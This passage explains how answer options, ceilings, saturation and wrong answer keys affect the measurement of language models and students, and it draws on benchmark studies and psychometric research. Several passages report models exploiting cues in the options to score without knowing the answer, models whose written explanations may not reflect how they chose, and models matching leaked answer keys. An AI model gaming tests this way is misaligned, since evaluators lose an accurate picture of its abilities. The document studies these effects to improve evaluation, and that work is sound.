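Most of the strongest recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to work with the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models a thousand questions from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question text, and had each model answer both directly and after reasoning. All the models scored well above chance on the options alone, and GPT-5 got 55.7 percent right on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. Reasoning improved accuracy significantly in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the full question. When they saw only the options, it improved accuracy significantly in 15, and giving GPT-5 Mini more room to reason hardly raised its score further.

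The researchers then read 180 of the reasoning texts that three models wrote about ARC options. Some used shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. More often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, noticed that three of the options belonged together, or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it chose a wrong answer. The models may have memorized some of the questions from their training data, although none of their guesses matched a question word for word.

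Balepur and colleagues argue from this that choices-only success isn't always a flaw. A model that works out the hidden question and answers it has used knowledge the test was meant to measure, much as a student with partial knowledge makes an informed guess. The model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how it reached its answer, but it passed three checks, including one for whether it mentioned clues the researchers had planted. People don't usually give a chatbot four possible answers with their question, though, so a score that depends on those options still overstates how well the model would do without them.

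Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured the effect with the question in place. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks and compared accuracy when the model saw the options before reasoning with accuracy when it never saw them. Their measure of exploitation is

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

where A_MC is accuracy with options, A_FT is accuracy on free answers and k is the number of options. This is the know-or-guess formula in another form. If a model knows a share A_FT of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, E is zero, so a positive E is the part of the multiple-choice score that neither knowledge nor luck explains.

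Nearly every model had a positive E. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher with options, and reasoning models gained even more. A model sometimes works out an answer, fails to find it on the list and takes the nearest option, as Gemma did with the entropy question, but this happened in only about 23 percent of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Some of the gap may come from the grading, because Raman and colleagues checked free answers with fixed rules that reject, for instance, a number with too many inaccurate decimal places.

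E also has a ceiling, which makes it a poor way to compare the strongest models. It cannot exceed (1 − 1/k)(1 − A_FT), because no model can score above 100 percent. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 77.34 percent of the questions without options, so with four options its E could be at most 0.17, even if it used every clue in the options.

The timing of the reasoning mattered a good deal. In one version of the test, the model first worked on the question alone, then saw the options and had to name a letter at once. Multiple-choice scores then stayed close to free-answer scores. This method works for models that can answer without reasoning, but most reasoning models start reasoning again as soon as the options appear.

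The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning makes models better at using options alone. Raman and colleagues found that even the weakest reasoning model beat the best non-reasoning model, while Balepur and colleagues found gains in fewer than half of their comparisons. This may be because Balepur and colleagues switched reasoning on and off within the same model, whereas Raman and colleagues compared different models, and their reasoning models were generally also newer and had more training of other kinds.

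Options can also mislead models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed them from HiToM, a benchmark about what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs. Reasoning models improved substantially, but a non-reasoning version of Qwen3-8B fell from 55.7 to 51.0 percent. In the paper's example, the reasoning model jumps between the options looking for reasons to accept one, but follows the story step by step when there are none. This looks like a kind of negative cueing that testers did not have in mind, since the whole list disturbs the reasoning and no single distractor needs to be attractive. Options also help less on such a task because the possible answers are already in the story.

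### Recognition and statistical traces

People and models thus use options in some of the same ways. People rely largely on recognition and partial knowledge, but they also use clues in careless wording when they find them. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* calls this use of clues test-wiseness, the ability to find the answer without the relevant knowledge. Professional editors try to remove such clues. The items in the American experiment had been edited this way and still became 15 points easier with options, which suggests that test-wiseness played a minor part there.

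Models also benefit from seeing the correct answer among the options. Raman and colleagues replaced one option in every question with a statement that no other option was correct. In a quarter of four-option questions, the option they replaced was the correct answer. Most models lost between 2 and 15 points when they reasoned about the question first and were then shown the altered options. A model that had already solved the problem should have lost little, because it could have recognized that its answer was missing. When models were given only the options, the same change cut the lead of reasoning models over other models from 12.63 to 5.29 points.

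Models can also learn statistical traces, which are small regularities in length, style or format left by whoever wrote the distractors. If a person wrote the key and a program wrote the distractors, the two may differ in the same way across thousands of items. A model can learn this difference if its training data include items made in the same way, whereas no student sees enough items to learn it. Balepur and colleagues suspect that models acquire some of their known biases towards certain options this way. There is still little direct evidence that traces account for much of the leading models' scores on ordinary tests. The contrast sets are evidence against this for the commonsense questions and models of 2024, and the hidden-stem test on FreeMedQA showed only a modest advantage.

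Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, devised another way to separate knowledge from test-taking skill. They invented an organ, the Glianorex, had language models write textbooks and multiple-choice questions about it, and tested other models on the questions. No model can have learned about the organ from real medical literature, so a score above chance must come from reasoning or from clues in the items. But models also wrote the answer options, which may well contain the kind of trace that Chandak and colleagues found in MMLU-Pro.

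Cueing affects comparisons between models much as blind guessing does, with the recovery rate in place of the guessing floor. If two models have the same recovery rate, their expected order stays the same but the gap between them shrinks. At the 43 percent recovery rate in the American experiment, a 10-point difference in knowledge becomes 5.7 points, compared with 7.5 under blind guessing among four options. If the rates differ, the gap can shrink, grow or reverse. For example, a model that knows 70 percent of the answers and recovers 20 percent of the rest scores 76, while one that knows 60 percent and recovers half of the rest scores 80. A later section covers how often the order changes.

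### Writing options that give less away

Balepur and colleagues take most of their remedies from school testing. The first is to write and check items against rules that testers have published since the 1980s, which require, among other things, that distractors be wrong but not too easy to rule out. They showed that OpenAI's o1 could apply such rules to a faulty MMLU question, but they recommend that people and models check items together because models make mistakes. An example from the study of reasoning models shows how following a rule can remove a clue. One question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, which was correct, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with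 a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the bottle.

The second remedy is to have the same author write the key and the distractors, from the same source and by the same method. HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday scenes continue, has human-written keys and model-written distractors, and it produced the highest choices-only accuracy that Balepur and colleagues knew of. But using a single author doesn't always work. Chandak and colleagues also tested an imitation of MMLU made with YourBench, a tool in which a language model writes the question and all the options. Their fine-tuned model got 61 percent right without the questions, compared with 39 percent on the original. When a model writes one option to be correct and the others to be wrong, it may well word the correct one differently.

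Benchmark makers can also use adversarial filtering, in which they train a simple program to find the correct answer from partial information and drop the items it solves. This removes only the items that the program can solve. Models prompted with only the options do worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself. After fine-tuning, however, Qwen3-4B reached 93 percent on GoldenSwag and 87 percent on HellaSwag. Balepur and colleagues suggest asking strong reasoning models to cheat on a draft benchmark and checking which items they solve, which would at least make the filter more like the models that will later take the test.

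MMLU-Pro added harder distractors as a remedy, with mixed results. In experiments by Raman and colleagues, its options gave away less to most models than MMLU's did, after adjusting for the number of options, but they gave away more to the model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned. Both findings can be true, because ten plausible options are harder to narrow down by common sense, while a model trained on the benchmark can learn to spot the options GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Reasoning models also did better on MMLU-Pro's options than other models did on MMLU's.

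Balepur and colleagues propose keeping the options but also asking models to explain their choice, so that a grader can see when a right answer rests on a bad reason. An explanation can also show that a model knows more than its choice suggests. In their example, a model picks "fuel" for the question about heat, light and sound, then explains that all three are forms of energy. However, explanations are harder to grade than letters, and models can write convincing ones that have little to do with how they chose.

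None of these changes prevents a person or model from recognizing the answer, because even a perfectly written list of options contains it. Chandak and colleagues think writing questions with one short, indisputable answer may be easier than writing better distractors. Mee and colleagues had to discard 29 items, which suggests that writing such questions also takes practice.

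## Ceilings: when high scores stop separating test takers

Answer options make most questions easier, and if a question is easy enough, almost every strong test taker gets it right. On a test full of such questions, the best students or models all score close to full marks, and the small differences between them could easily be luck. Item response theory uses a quantity called item information to measure how well a question separates test takers at a given level of ability, and an easy question has little of it for strong test takers.

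Information depends on two things: how fast the chance of success rises with ability, and how much a single answer varies by chance. On the logistic curve the slope at any point is aP(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P the chance of a correct answer. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of P(1 − P). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives

information = a²P(1 − P)

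The information in a test is the sum of the information in its items, and the standard error of a test taker's estimated ability is one divided by the square root of that sum.

If an item's discrimination, a, is 1, the item provides the most information, 0.25 units, when a model has an even chance of passing it. The information falls to 0.09 at a 90 percent chance and about 0.01 at 99 percent, so it takes about 25 items at 99 percent to measure ability as precisely as one well-matched item. Random error shrinks near the ceiling because a model that nearly always succeeds gives very predictable results, but the slope, which is how much the chance of passing rises with ability, shrinks faster. If one model passes 99 percent of some very easy items and a better one passes 99.5 percent, they will miss about 10 and 5 items out of a thousand, and the difference between those counts has a standard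 deviation of about 4 from chance alone.

### How many questions it takes to separate two strong models

Two models with abilities of 3.0 and 3.5 should score 88.1 and 92.4 percent on constructed-response items with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1. On n items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √((0.105 + 0.070)/n), where 0.105 and 0.070 are the two models' values of P(1 − P). The expected gap of 4.3 points equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, when n is about 360.

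Answer options may make the items easier, because test takers can recognize the right answer or eliminate wrong ones. We can represent this by lowering the difficulty from 1 to 0. Options also allow blind guessing, so with four options the curve does not fall below 25 percent.

| Items | Score at ability 3.0 | Score at ability 3.5 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed response, difficulty 1 | 88.1% | 92.4% | 360 |
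| Guessing added, difficulty still 1 | 91.1% | 94.3% | 490 |
| Difficulty lowered to 0, no guessing | 95.3% | 97.1% | 860 |
| Difficulty lowered to 0, guessing added | 96.4% | 97.8% | 1,160 |

Making the items easier multiplies the number needed by 2.4, while guessing multiplies it by less than 1.4. Most of the loss therefore comes from the lower difficulty.

Is a full unit of difficulty a realistic amount of help? In the experiment at the National Board of Medical Examiners, options raised the average success rate from 65 to 80 percent, which is a shift of about 0.8 on the same scale. That shift already includes any lucky guesses, so the example probably exaggerates the effect a little. In other respects it is too optimistic. If the expected gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will fall short of the threshold half the time, and an evaluator who wants an 80 percent chance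 of detecting the difference needs about twice as many items. (If the two models tend to miss the same items, fewer will do.)

An evaluator could also keep the options and write harder questions. With four options, full guessing and a difficulty of 2, the same two models should score about 80 and 86 percent. The evaluator would then need about 250 items to separate them, fewer than for the constructed-response test at a difficulty of 1.

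Easier items help distinguish weak models. Distinguishing two models with abilities of −1.0 and −0.5 takes about 240 constructed-response items at a difficulty of 1, but only 140 at a difficulty of 0. Guessing then raises the number to about 290. Answer options make items easier, which helps when comparing weak models, but they also allow guessing, which makes the comparison less precise. Near the ceiling, both effects reduce precision.

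### Precision in tests of students

If constructed-response items separate test takers better for some reason other than difficulty, they should show higher discrimination than multiple-choice items of the same difficulty. Mee and colleagues measured discrimination as the correlation between getting an item right and the student's ability, estimated from the rest of the exam. It averaged 0.18 for items with options and 0.19 for the same items without them. The rest of the exam was entirely multiple-choice, so any bias should have favoured the multiple-choice versions.

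Item discriminations in the two formats correlated at only 0.17, so an item that discriminated well in one format did not reliably do so in the other. Much of this mismatch may be noise, because with about 176 students per version, each item's discrimination has a standard error of roughly 0.08, almost half the average discrimination.

Some earlier studies had found a larger advantage for short answers. In one that Mee and colleagues review, reliability was 0.91 for short answers and about 0.85 for matched multiple-choice items; in a follow-up, it was 0.73 and 0.69. Mee and colleagues suggest that greater difficulty may fully explain this advantage, because short answers bring the average success rate closer to one half, where items are most informative. Their simulation, which could make items harder without changing anything else about them, as is impossible with real items, suggested that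 the higher discrimination of short answers "could well be accounted for by the increase in difficulty".

A rough calculation supports them. If every item had the average difficulty, P(1 − P) would rise from 0.16 with options to 0.23 without them. The correlation between an item and ability grows with the square root of that quantity, so the change in difficulty alone should raise it from 0.18 to about 0.21. It was actually 0.19, so there is no extra increase to attribute to the format itself. The calculation ignores how widely the items varied in difficulty, and some of the short-answer versions were so hard that they must have lowered the average correlation.

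Students also took longer over the short answers, 105 seconds per item compared with 83 for multiple choice. Mee and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice exam could therefore fit about 28 percent more items into the same testing time. This would raise its reliability in the follow-up study from 0.69 to 0.74, slightly above the short answers' 0.73. In a 1994 study of the American Advanced Placement chemistry exam, essays needed about 20 times as much exam time as multiple choice to yield the same information about an average student. Testing time matters less for language models, which can answer thousands of questions in either format at similar cost.

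A test's purpose determines where it needs to be precise. A medical licensing exam is used to decide who passes, and Mee and colleagues note that its present questions are well matched to students near the pass mark. Harder questions would measure most other students better but those near the pass mark worse. A leaderboard that developers use to choose among the best models needs to be precise at the top of the scale, but most benchmarks lose precision there as models improve.

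Schult and Sparfeldt (2016), in *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS*, compared how precisely multiple-choice and constructed-response items measure ability across its whole range. They used fourth-grade items from two international tests, PIRLS for reading and TIMSS for mathematics, with item difficulty and discrimination estimated from the answers of 119,413 and 160,922 children respectively. In reading, the formats were about equally informative overall. Multiple choice was more precise within about one standard deviation of the mean, and constructed response was more precise for children two or more standard deviations above or below it. In mathematics, multiple choice was more precise only between 0.1 and 1.8 standard deviations above the mean.

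The constructed-response items also covered a wider range of difficulty than the multiple-choice items, which weakens this evidence that constructed responses reveal differences among the strongest test takers. The variance of their difficulties was 1.61 times as large in reading and 1.69 times as large in mathematics. Schult and Sparfeldt conclude that both tests lacked good multiple-choice items that were very easy or very hard, and add that item writers can produce such items, for example by improving the distractors.

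The two sets of items also differed in content and scoring. In the reading test, 28 constructed-response items but only 6 multiple-choice items required children to interpret and combine ideas. Some constructed responses could earn two or three marks, so a single item could distinguish more than two levels of performance. We therefore can't tell from the result how precision would have changed if the multiple-choice items had been given without their options.

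### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

The broadest comparison for language models comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who took the scores of the five best models on each of 60 text benchmarks. Since nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, they treat the highest score that any model has reached as the ceiling. To measure saturation, they compute

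R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five best models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to its error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

Their standard error is larger than the usual one because they replace the number of items with its square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. A benchmark of 1,000 items counts as if it had about 32. If its best model scores 92 percent and its fifth-best 88, the index is 0.75, which is high saturation. If all 1,000 items counted, the same gap would be three standard errors and the index would be nearly zero. A high index therefore means the top scores are close together, but an ordinary significance test might still separate the models.

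Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice mattered by counting every item. The benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3 percent stayed in the same band on a five-band scale from very low to very high. Comparisons between groups of benchmarks are therefore more trustworthy than the band assigned to any one benchmark.

Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Saturation levels did not differ meaningfully between the 28 closed-ended benchmarks, which use formats such as multiple choice or true/false, and the 31 open-ended ones. The two groups were similar in age, so age is unlikely to have hidden an effect of format. A regression that also controlled for the number of items, the language, whether the test data were public and several other properties showed no reliable effect of format either.

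Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9 percent among those under two years old and 54.5 percent among those over five, although this trend alone was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues think that developers' repeated efforts to improve on a fixed set of questions gradually bring the top scores together. Their data fit this explanation but can't rule out others, such as older benchmarks having been easier from the start.

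The effect of test size partly follows from the formula for the index. For the same two scores, a benchmark with four times as many items gets an R² twice as large and so a lower index. Larger tests do measure more precisely, as the calculation with 360 and 1,160 items illustrates. But the index already includes the number of items, so a regression on it is not independent evidence for the effect of test size.

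Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators not to assume that switching from multiple choice to open-ended answers will keep a benchmark useful for much longer. But no benchmark in their data made that switch. The multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks contain different questions on different subjects, and creators choose format and difficulty together. Someone who writes multiple-choice questions for experts may choose harder ones to offset the help that options give. The two kinds of benchmark could then saturate equally often even if removing the options made every question harder.

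The groups are also small, with 28 and 31 benchmarks. At these sizes, the difference between two saturation rates near one half has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so a moderate advantage for either format could have gone unnoticed. The open-ended group includes any benchmark that asks for generated text, and many of those tasks have no natural multiple-choice version.

The study is more useful to someone planning a new benchmark than to someone deciding whether to remove the options from an old one. That decision requires testing the same items in both formats, as in the comparison on GPQA-Diamond, where models scored lower without options. The two kinds of evidence don't conflict. If removing the options raises the difficulty by one unit, the benchmark regains precision at the top until models gain about one unit of ability, then begins to saturate again.

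### Changing the difficulty without changing the format

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on questions about that day's BBC News reports. The main test had 2,100 five-option questions over 14 days in February 2026, and four of the six chatbots scored above 90 percent. The researchers then made harder versions of the English questions from four of those days by adding a false detail to each. In one, they asked what percentage of a policy document the White House had already carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article attributed the figure, 53 percent, to the Center for Progressive Reform.

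On ordinary questions from those four days, the four chatbots in this part of the study scored between 88 and 96 percent. On the altered questions, xAI's Grok 4 scored 70 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 19 percent. Both sets were multiple-choice, but the gap between the best and worst models widened from 8 points to 51. With 100 questions per model, that is an increase from about 2 standard errors to more than 8. The order hardly changed, with Grok 4 leading and GPT-5 last on both sets, but Grok 4 scored 15 points higher than Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the altered questions after tying with it on the ordinary ones.

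The false details made the questions harder, but they also tested two skills that the ordinary questions hadn't, noticing a misleading question and finding the right facts in spite of it. Chatbots that were better at one skill weren't always better at the other. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78 percent of the false details but answered only 46 percent of the questions correctly, whereas Grok 4 noticed 59 percent and answered 70 percent correctly. The altered questions also had a sixth option, "insufficient information to answer". Some of the extra spread therefore reflects a different ability, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the 51 points. The results still show that one multiple-choice test can separate models that score almost equally on another.

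FrontierMath Tier 4, by contrast, is a constructed-response benchmark that became too easy. The research organisation Epoch AI built it from problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers, with each problem based on a few weeks of original work. The problems have no answer options. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. Blind guessing is close to useless on such problems.

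When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the one problem no earlier model had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, and OpenAI also describes it that way in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but the saturation doesn't depend on that access, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 90.2 percent.

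The scores now rest on 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6 percent means 40 correct answers and Claude Fable 5's 90.2 percent means 37. A lead of three problems is only about 1.4 standard errors. The test's small size, along with its ceiling, makes high-scoring models hard to separate. With several hundred problems of the same difficulty, a 7-point gap would be clear evidence that one model was better.

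Tier 4 also separated models poorly at its launch, because scores were too low. Since P(1 − P) is the same at 5 and 95 percent, an item that almost no model can solve separates models as poorly as one that almost every model can. A newer test from the same organisation already has this problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős and asked models to settle them with proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 percent), and the four other models solved none. The test shows that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that the others did not, but it can't rank those four.

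Both FrontierMath tests require constructed answers, and both stop separating models when the questions are much too easy or much too hard for them. A benchmark that has to last for years therefore needs questions that range widely in difficulty, or new questions as models improve.

### Wrong answers in the key

Scores can also stop rising because the answer key contains mistakes. If a share e of the items on a constructed-response test have a wrong key, a model that always finds the true answer will score 1 − e. The same model may do slightly better on multiple choice, because when the true answer is missing from the options, it has to choose one of the others and may pick the one marked correct in the key.

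FrontierMath shows how common mistakes can be even in questions that experts have written and checked. In May 2026 Epoch AI's page for the whole benchmark, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to QbitAI, and Epoch AI had two language models look for suspicious problems before mathematicians checked each one. The revised version of June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350.

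Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7 others. If the benchmark had rejected the correct answer to all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 percent before the revision. This is a worst case, because some corrections may have left the recorded answer unchanged. The scores of 5 and 97.6 percent come from different versions of the test, but the revision can't explain much of the rise, since 5 percent under a ceiling of 62 is equivalent to only about 8 percent under a ceiling of 100.

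An answer key can also match its source but be factually wrong. In an example from Suzgun and colleagues, the BBC article behind the question gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles. The standard figure is 4,096 kilometres, or about 2,545 miles, and the two figures matched different answer options. The researchers kept the article's figure as the correct answer, so a chatbot that looked up the standard one was marked wrong. Among their 2,100 questions, they corrected four outright defects and scored a handful of debatable items as written.

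Wrong answer keys lower scores, but their effect on the spread of scores depends on how the models answer the faulty items. If every model gives the true answer, or some other answer that doesn't match the key, they all score zero on those items, and the items don't help separate the models. If 5 percent of the items are like this, the difference between the two strong models' scores shrinks by a twentieth and their order stays the same. The test that needed 860 questions to separate them would then need about 910.

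Wrong keys do more harm if weaker models make the same mistakes as the key writer. Suppose that 5 percent of keys are wrong, and that models A and B correctly answer 99 and 97 percent of the correctly keyed questions. A never matches a wrong key, so it scores 94.05 percent. B repeats some common misconceptions and matches 30 percent of the wrong keys, so it scores 93.65 percent. A leads by 2 points on the correctly keyed questions but by only 0.4 on the whole test. If B matched 40 percent of the wrong keys, it would score 94.15 percent and overtake A. Near a ceiling, a few faulty items can affect the ranking as much as real differences in knowledge.

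The same arithmetic applies to MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Each percentage point of wrong keys takes about one point off the score of a model that makes no mistakes. This loss hardly matters when the best models score 60 percent, but it becomes important when they score in the nineties. A model can exceed 1 − e only by giving wrong answers that match the key. It may have made the same mistakes as the key's author or learned the recorded answers from a leaked copy of the test.

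Some benchmarks stop separating models at scores far below full marks. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the saturation index to different types of task. All the mathematics benchmarks with high saturation had nearly perfect top scores, but on two question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC, the leading models clustered well below 100 percent. Majumdar attributes such plateaus to questions that don't contain enough information to determine the answer. Wrong answer keys or a grader that rejects correct answers could produce the same pattern, so the plateau alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

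These errors remain when evaluators remove the options from a multiple-choice benchmark, because they usually keep the old key as the grader's reference answer. The errors may even lower strong models' scores more in the new format. A model that sees the options can sometimes tell which answer the examiner had in mind, even if the question is badly worded or the correct answer is missing. Without the options, it will give the correct answer and be marked wrong, and an evaluator who compares the two scores may mistake part of the drop for missing knowledge.

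## Whether the two formats measure the same ability

Removing the options makes most questions harder, but it may also change what they measure. If the ability stays the same, a developer can keep strong models from reaching the maximum score by writing harder multiple-choice questions. But if producing an answer requires a separate ability, multiple-choice questions won't measure it, however hard they are. Two tests have construct equivalence if they measure the same ability, apart from differences in scale and random error. Their scores can differ in level and spread, but if both tests were long enough, they would rank all test takers in the same order.

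### How testers check for equivalence

The most direct evidence is the correlation between scores on the two tests. Random error lowers it even if both tests measure exactly the same thing, so testers correct for unreliability:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If each test has a reliability of 0.80 and their scores correlate at 0.76, the corrected correlation is 0.95. Two equivalent tests with the same reliabilities would correlate at 0.80, which the formula corrects to 1. The result depends heavily on the reliability estimates. If both were 0.75 instead, the corrected correlation would be 1.01, which is impossible for a real correlation, and the small difference between the formats would disappear.

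Factor analysis explains the correlations among scores on many items or subtests by a few unobserved variables, called factors. To compare formats, a researcher can fit one model in which every item depends on a single factor and another in which each format has its own factor. If separate factors don't improve the fit, or if they correlate at 1, there is no evidence in the data that the formats measure different abilities. Correlations between factors don't need to be corrected for random error, because the model already separates each item's error from the factors.

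In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter comparison, in which researchers measure several traits by several methods. Suppose pupils take a multiple-choice test and a written test in each of two skills, spelling and grammar. If the formats are equivalent, the two spelling scores should agree more closely than a spelling score and a grammar score from the same format. If scores from the same format agree more closely even when the skills differ, the format is influencing the results. Researchers can separate the effect of the method from that of the trait only if they test every trait by every method.

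### The same questions in both formats

Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, gave 199 eighth-graders the same questions in three formats: constructed response, ordinary multiple choice, and multiple choice with elimination scoring, where pupils cross out wrong options. They used two sets of mathematical reasoning items and two sets of verbal comprehension items, which made 12 tests. They found no evidence that the formats measured different things in mathematics. In verbal comprehension, the constructed-response tests measured something different from both kinds of multiple choice.

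To look for the source of any difference, Traub and Fisher also tested the pupils on recall, recognition, following directions and willingness to take risks, which might affect one format more than another. Five factors accounted for the correlations among the 12 main tests. The two largest were mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and only one of the other three looked even weakly like a format factor. The memory and risk tests did not correlate with these minor factors as Traub and Fisher had expected, so the verbal difference remained unexplained. With 199 pupils, the study could have missed a small difference in mathematics. The pupils also saw the same content in several formats, and anything they remembered would have made the formats look more alike.

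Michael Rodriguez pooled the correlations from studies of this kind in a 2003 meta-analysis. *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* (Goecke, Staab and colleagues, 2022) reports in its review of earlier work that the meta-analysis supported equivalence overall, with a correlation close to 1 when both formats used the same stem. Rodriguez had written a year earlier that the two formats measure the same thing "if we write them to do so".

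Goecke and colleagues ran two online studies of general knowledge in Germany, with questions such as the capital of Sweden. People answered some questions with four options, some with only a hint, such as the first letter of the answer, and some with neither. In the first study, which had 142 participants with usable data, each question appeared in all three formats. According to the regression table in *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*, the odds of a right answer were 0.38 times as high with only a hint as with four options, and 0.21 times as high with neither. Someone with a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly from four options would therefore have about a 28 percent chance with only a hint and a 17 percent chance with neither.

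In the second study, 300 people answered 24 questions in each format. Goecke and colleagues used factor models to check whether the formats measured different things and found no sign that they did, although removing the options had greatly changed the level of the scores. The questions had short factual answers, much like those that remain when researchers remove the options from a benchmark such as MMLU.

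### Different questions in each format

Many exams use both multiple-choice and constructed-response questions. These exams give researchers plenty of data, but the two sets of questions differ in content as well as format. Bennett, Rock and Wang (1990), in *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, analysed the Advanced Placement exam in computer science, which American high school students take after a year-long course. They split the students at random into two halves, and a single factor fitted the data best in both. They suggest that the two kinds of question may call on overlapping processes, or that a one-year course gives students little opportunity to develop different skills.

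If the second explanation is right, equivalence depends on the students as well as on the questions. Students who learn to recognise and produce the same material in the same lessons will tend to be good at both or bad at both. Language models differ in their training data and methods, so a developer might improve one skill more than the other. Evidence from students therefore makes equivalence plausible for models but can't establish it.

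*On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer, 1993) fitted item response models to the Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and American history. The constructed-response sections added little information to the multiple-choice sections. Students could choose which constructed-response questions to answer, and scoring them on their choice of questions gave almost as much information as scoring their answers.

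Other analyses of these exams found that the open questions correlated less with one another than with the multiple-choice section. This can happen even if both formats measure the same ability. If the essays have a reliability of 0.5 and the multiple-choice section 0.9, two equivalent sets of essays would correlate at 0.5, but essays and multiple choice would correlate at √(0.5 × 0.9), or 0.67. A few hand-marked essays may add little to an exam because their scores are unreliable. Unreliability matters less for short-answer benchmarks, which can include thousands of questions.

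In *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment*, Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor (2007) tried to give open questions a better chance of measuring something new. For an Ohio test of reading and mathematics, they avoided open questions that would have worked just as well as multiple choice. One question they used asked third-graders to fill in a Venn diagram comparing two passages about squirrels. They analysed the answers of 3,918 pupils in grades 3 to 8 and estimated the correlation between a multiple-choice factor and an open-question factor for each grade and subject. They had to drop three of the six grades in mathematics because the items of one format did not fit a single factor.

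The nine remaining correlations ranged from 0.95 to 1.01. Only sixth-grade reading, at 0.96, differed significantly from 1 (p = 0.04), and nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 37 percent of the time. However, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the correlation is 1. In fourth grade it was 0.95 in both subjects, and with 467 pupils the researchers could not distinguish this from 1. The open questions also measured willingness to write. On one reading question, 32 percent of third-graders left the answer blank, while no multiple-choice item was left blank by more than 1 percent.

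Researchers can also check whether scores from both formats predict something outside the test equally well. Schult and Sparfeldt analysed international reading and mathematics tests and found that scores from each format had a correlation of about 0.5 with German pupils' school grades. The correlations for the two formats differed by at most 0.02.

### Essays, verbal tasks and gender

The clearest evidence that the two formats don't measure the same ability comes from tests of writing. Stevens and Clauser's *Multitrait-Multimethod Comparisons of Selected and Constructed Response Assessments of Language Achievement* compared six multiple-choice language subtests with a writing assessment in two samples of about 4,000 children each. Both assessments were meant to cover the same skills, such as punctuation and word usage. For the writing assessment, children practised in class with feedback,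 then copied out their best piece, and graders gave it four scores, each from 1 to 3.

| Average correlation between scores | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Same skill, different formats | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Different skills, different formats | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Different skills, same format | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Campbell and Fiske's comparison gives clear evidence here that the two formats are not equivalent. Children's multiple-choice punctuation scores correlated far more strongly with their other multiple-choice scores than with their marks for punctuation in writing. Correlations between formats were about the same whether or not the two scores were for the same skill. The delay of months between the multiple-choice test and the later writing can't explain this result. Stevens and Clauser corrected for it by assuming that both assessments had a reliability of 0.70 over a year,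 and the same-skill correlations were still only 0.53 and 0.34.

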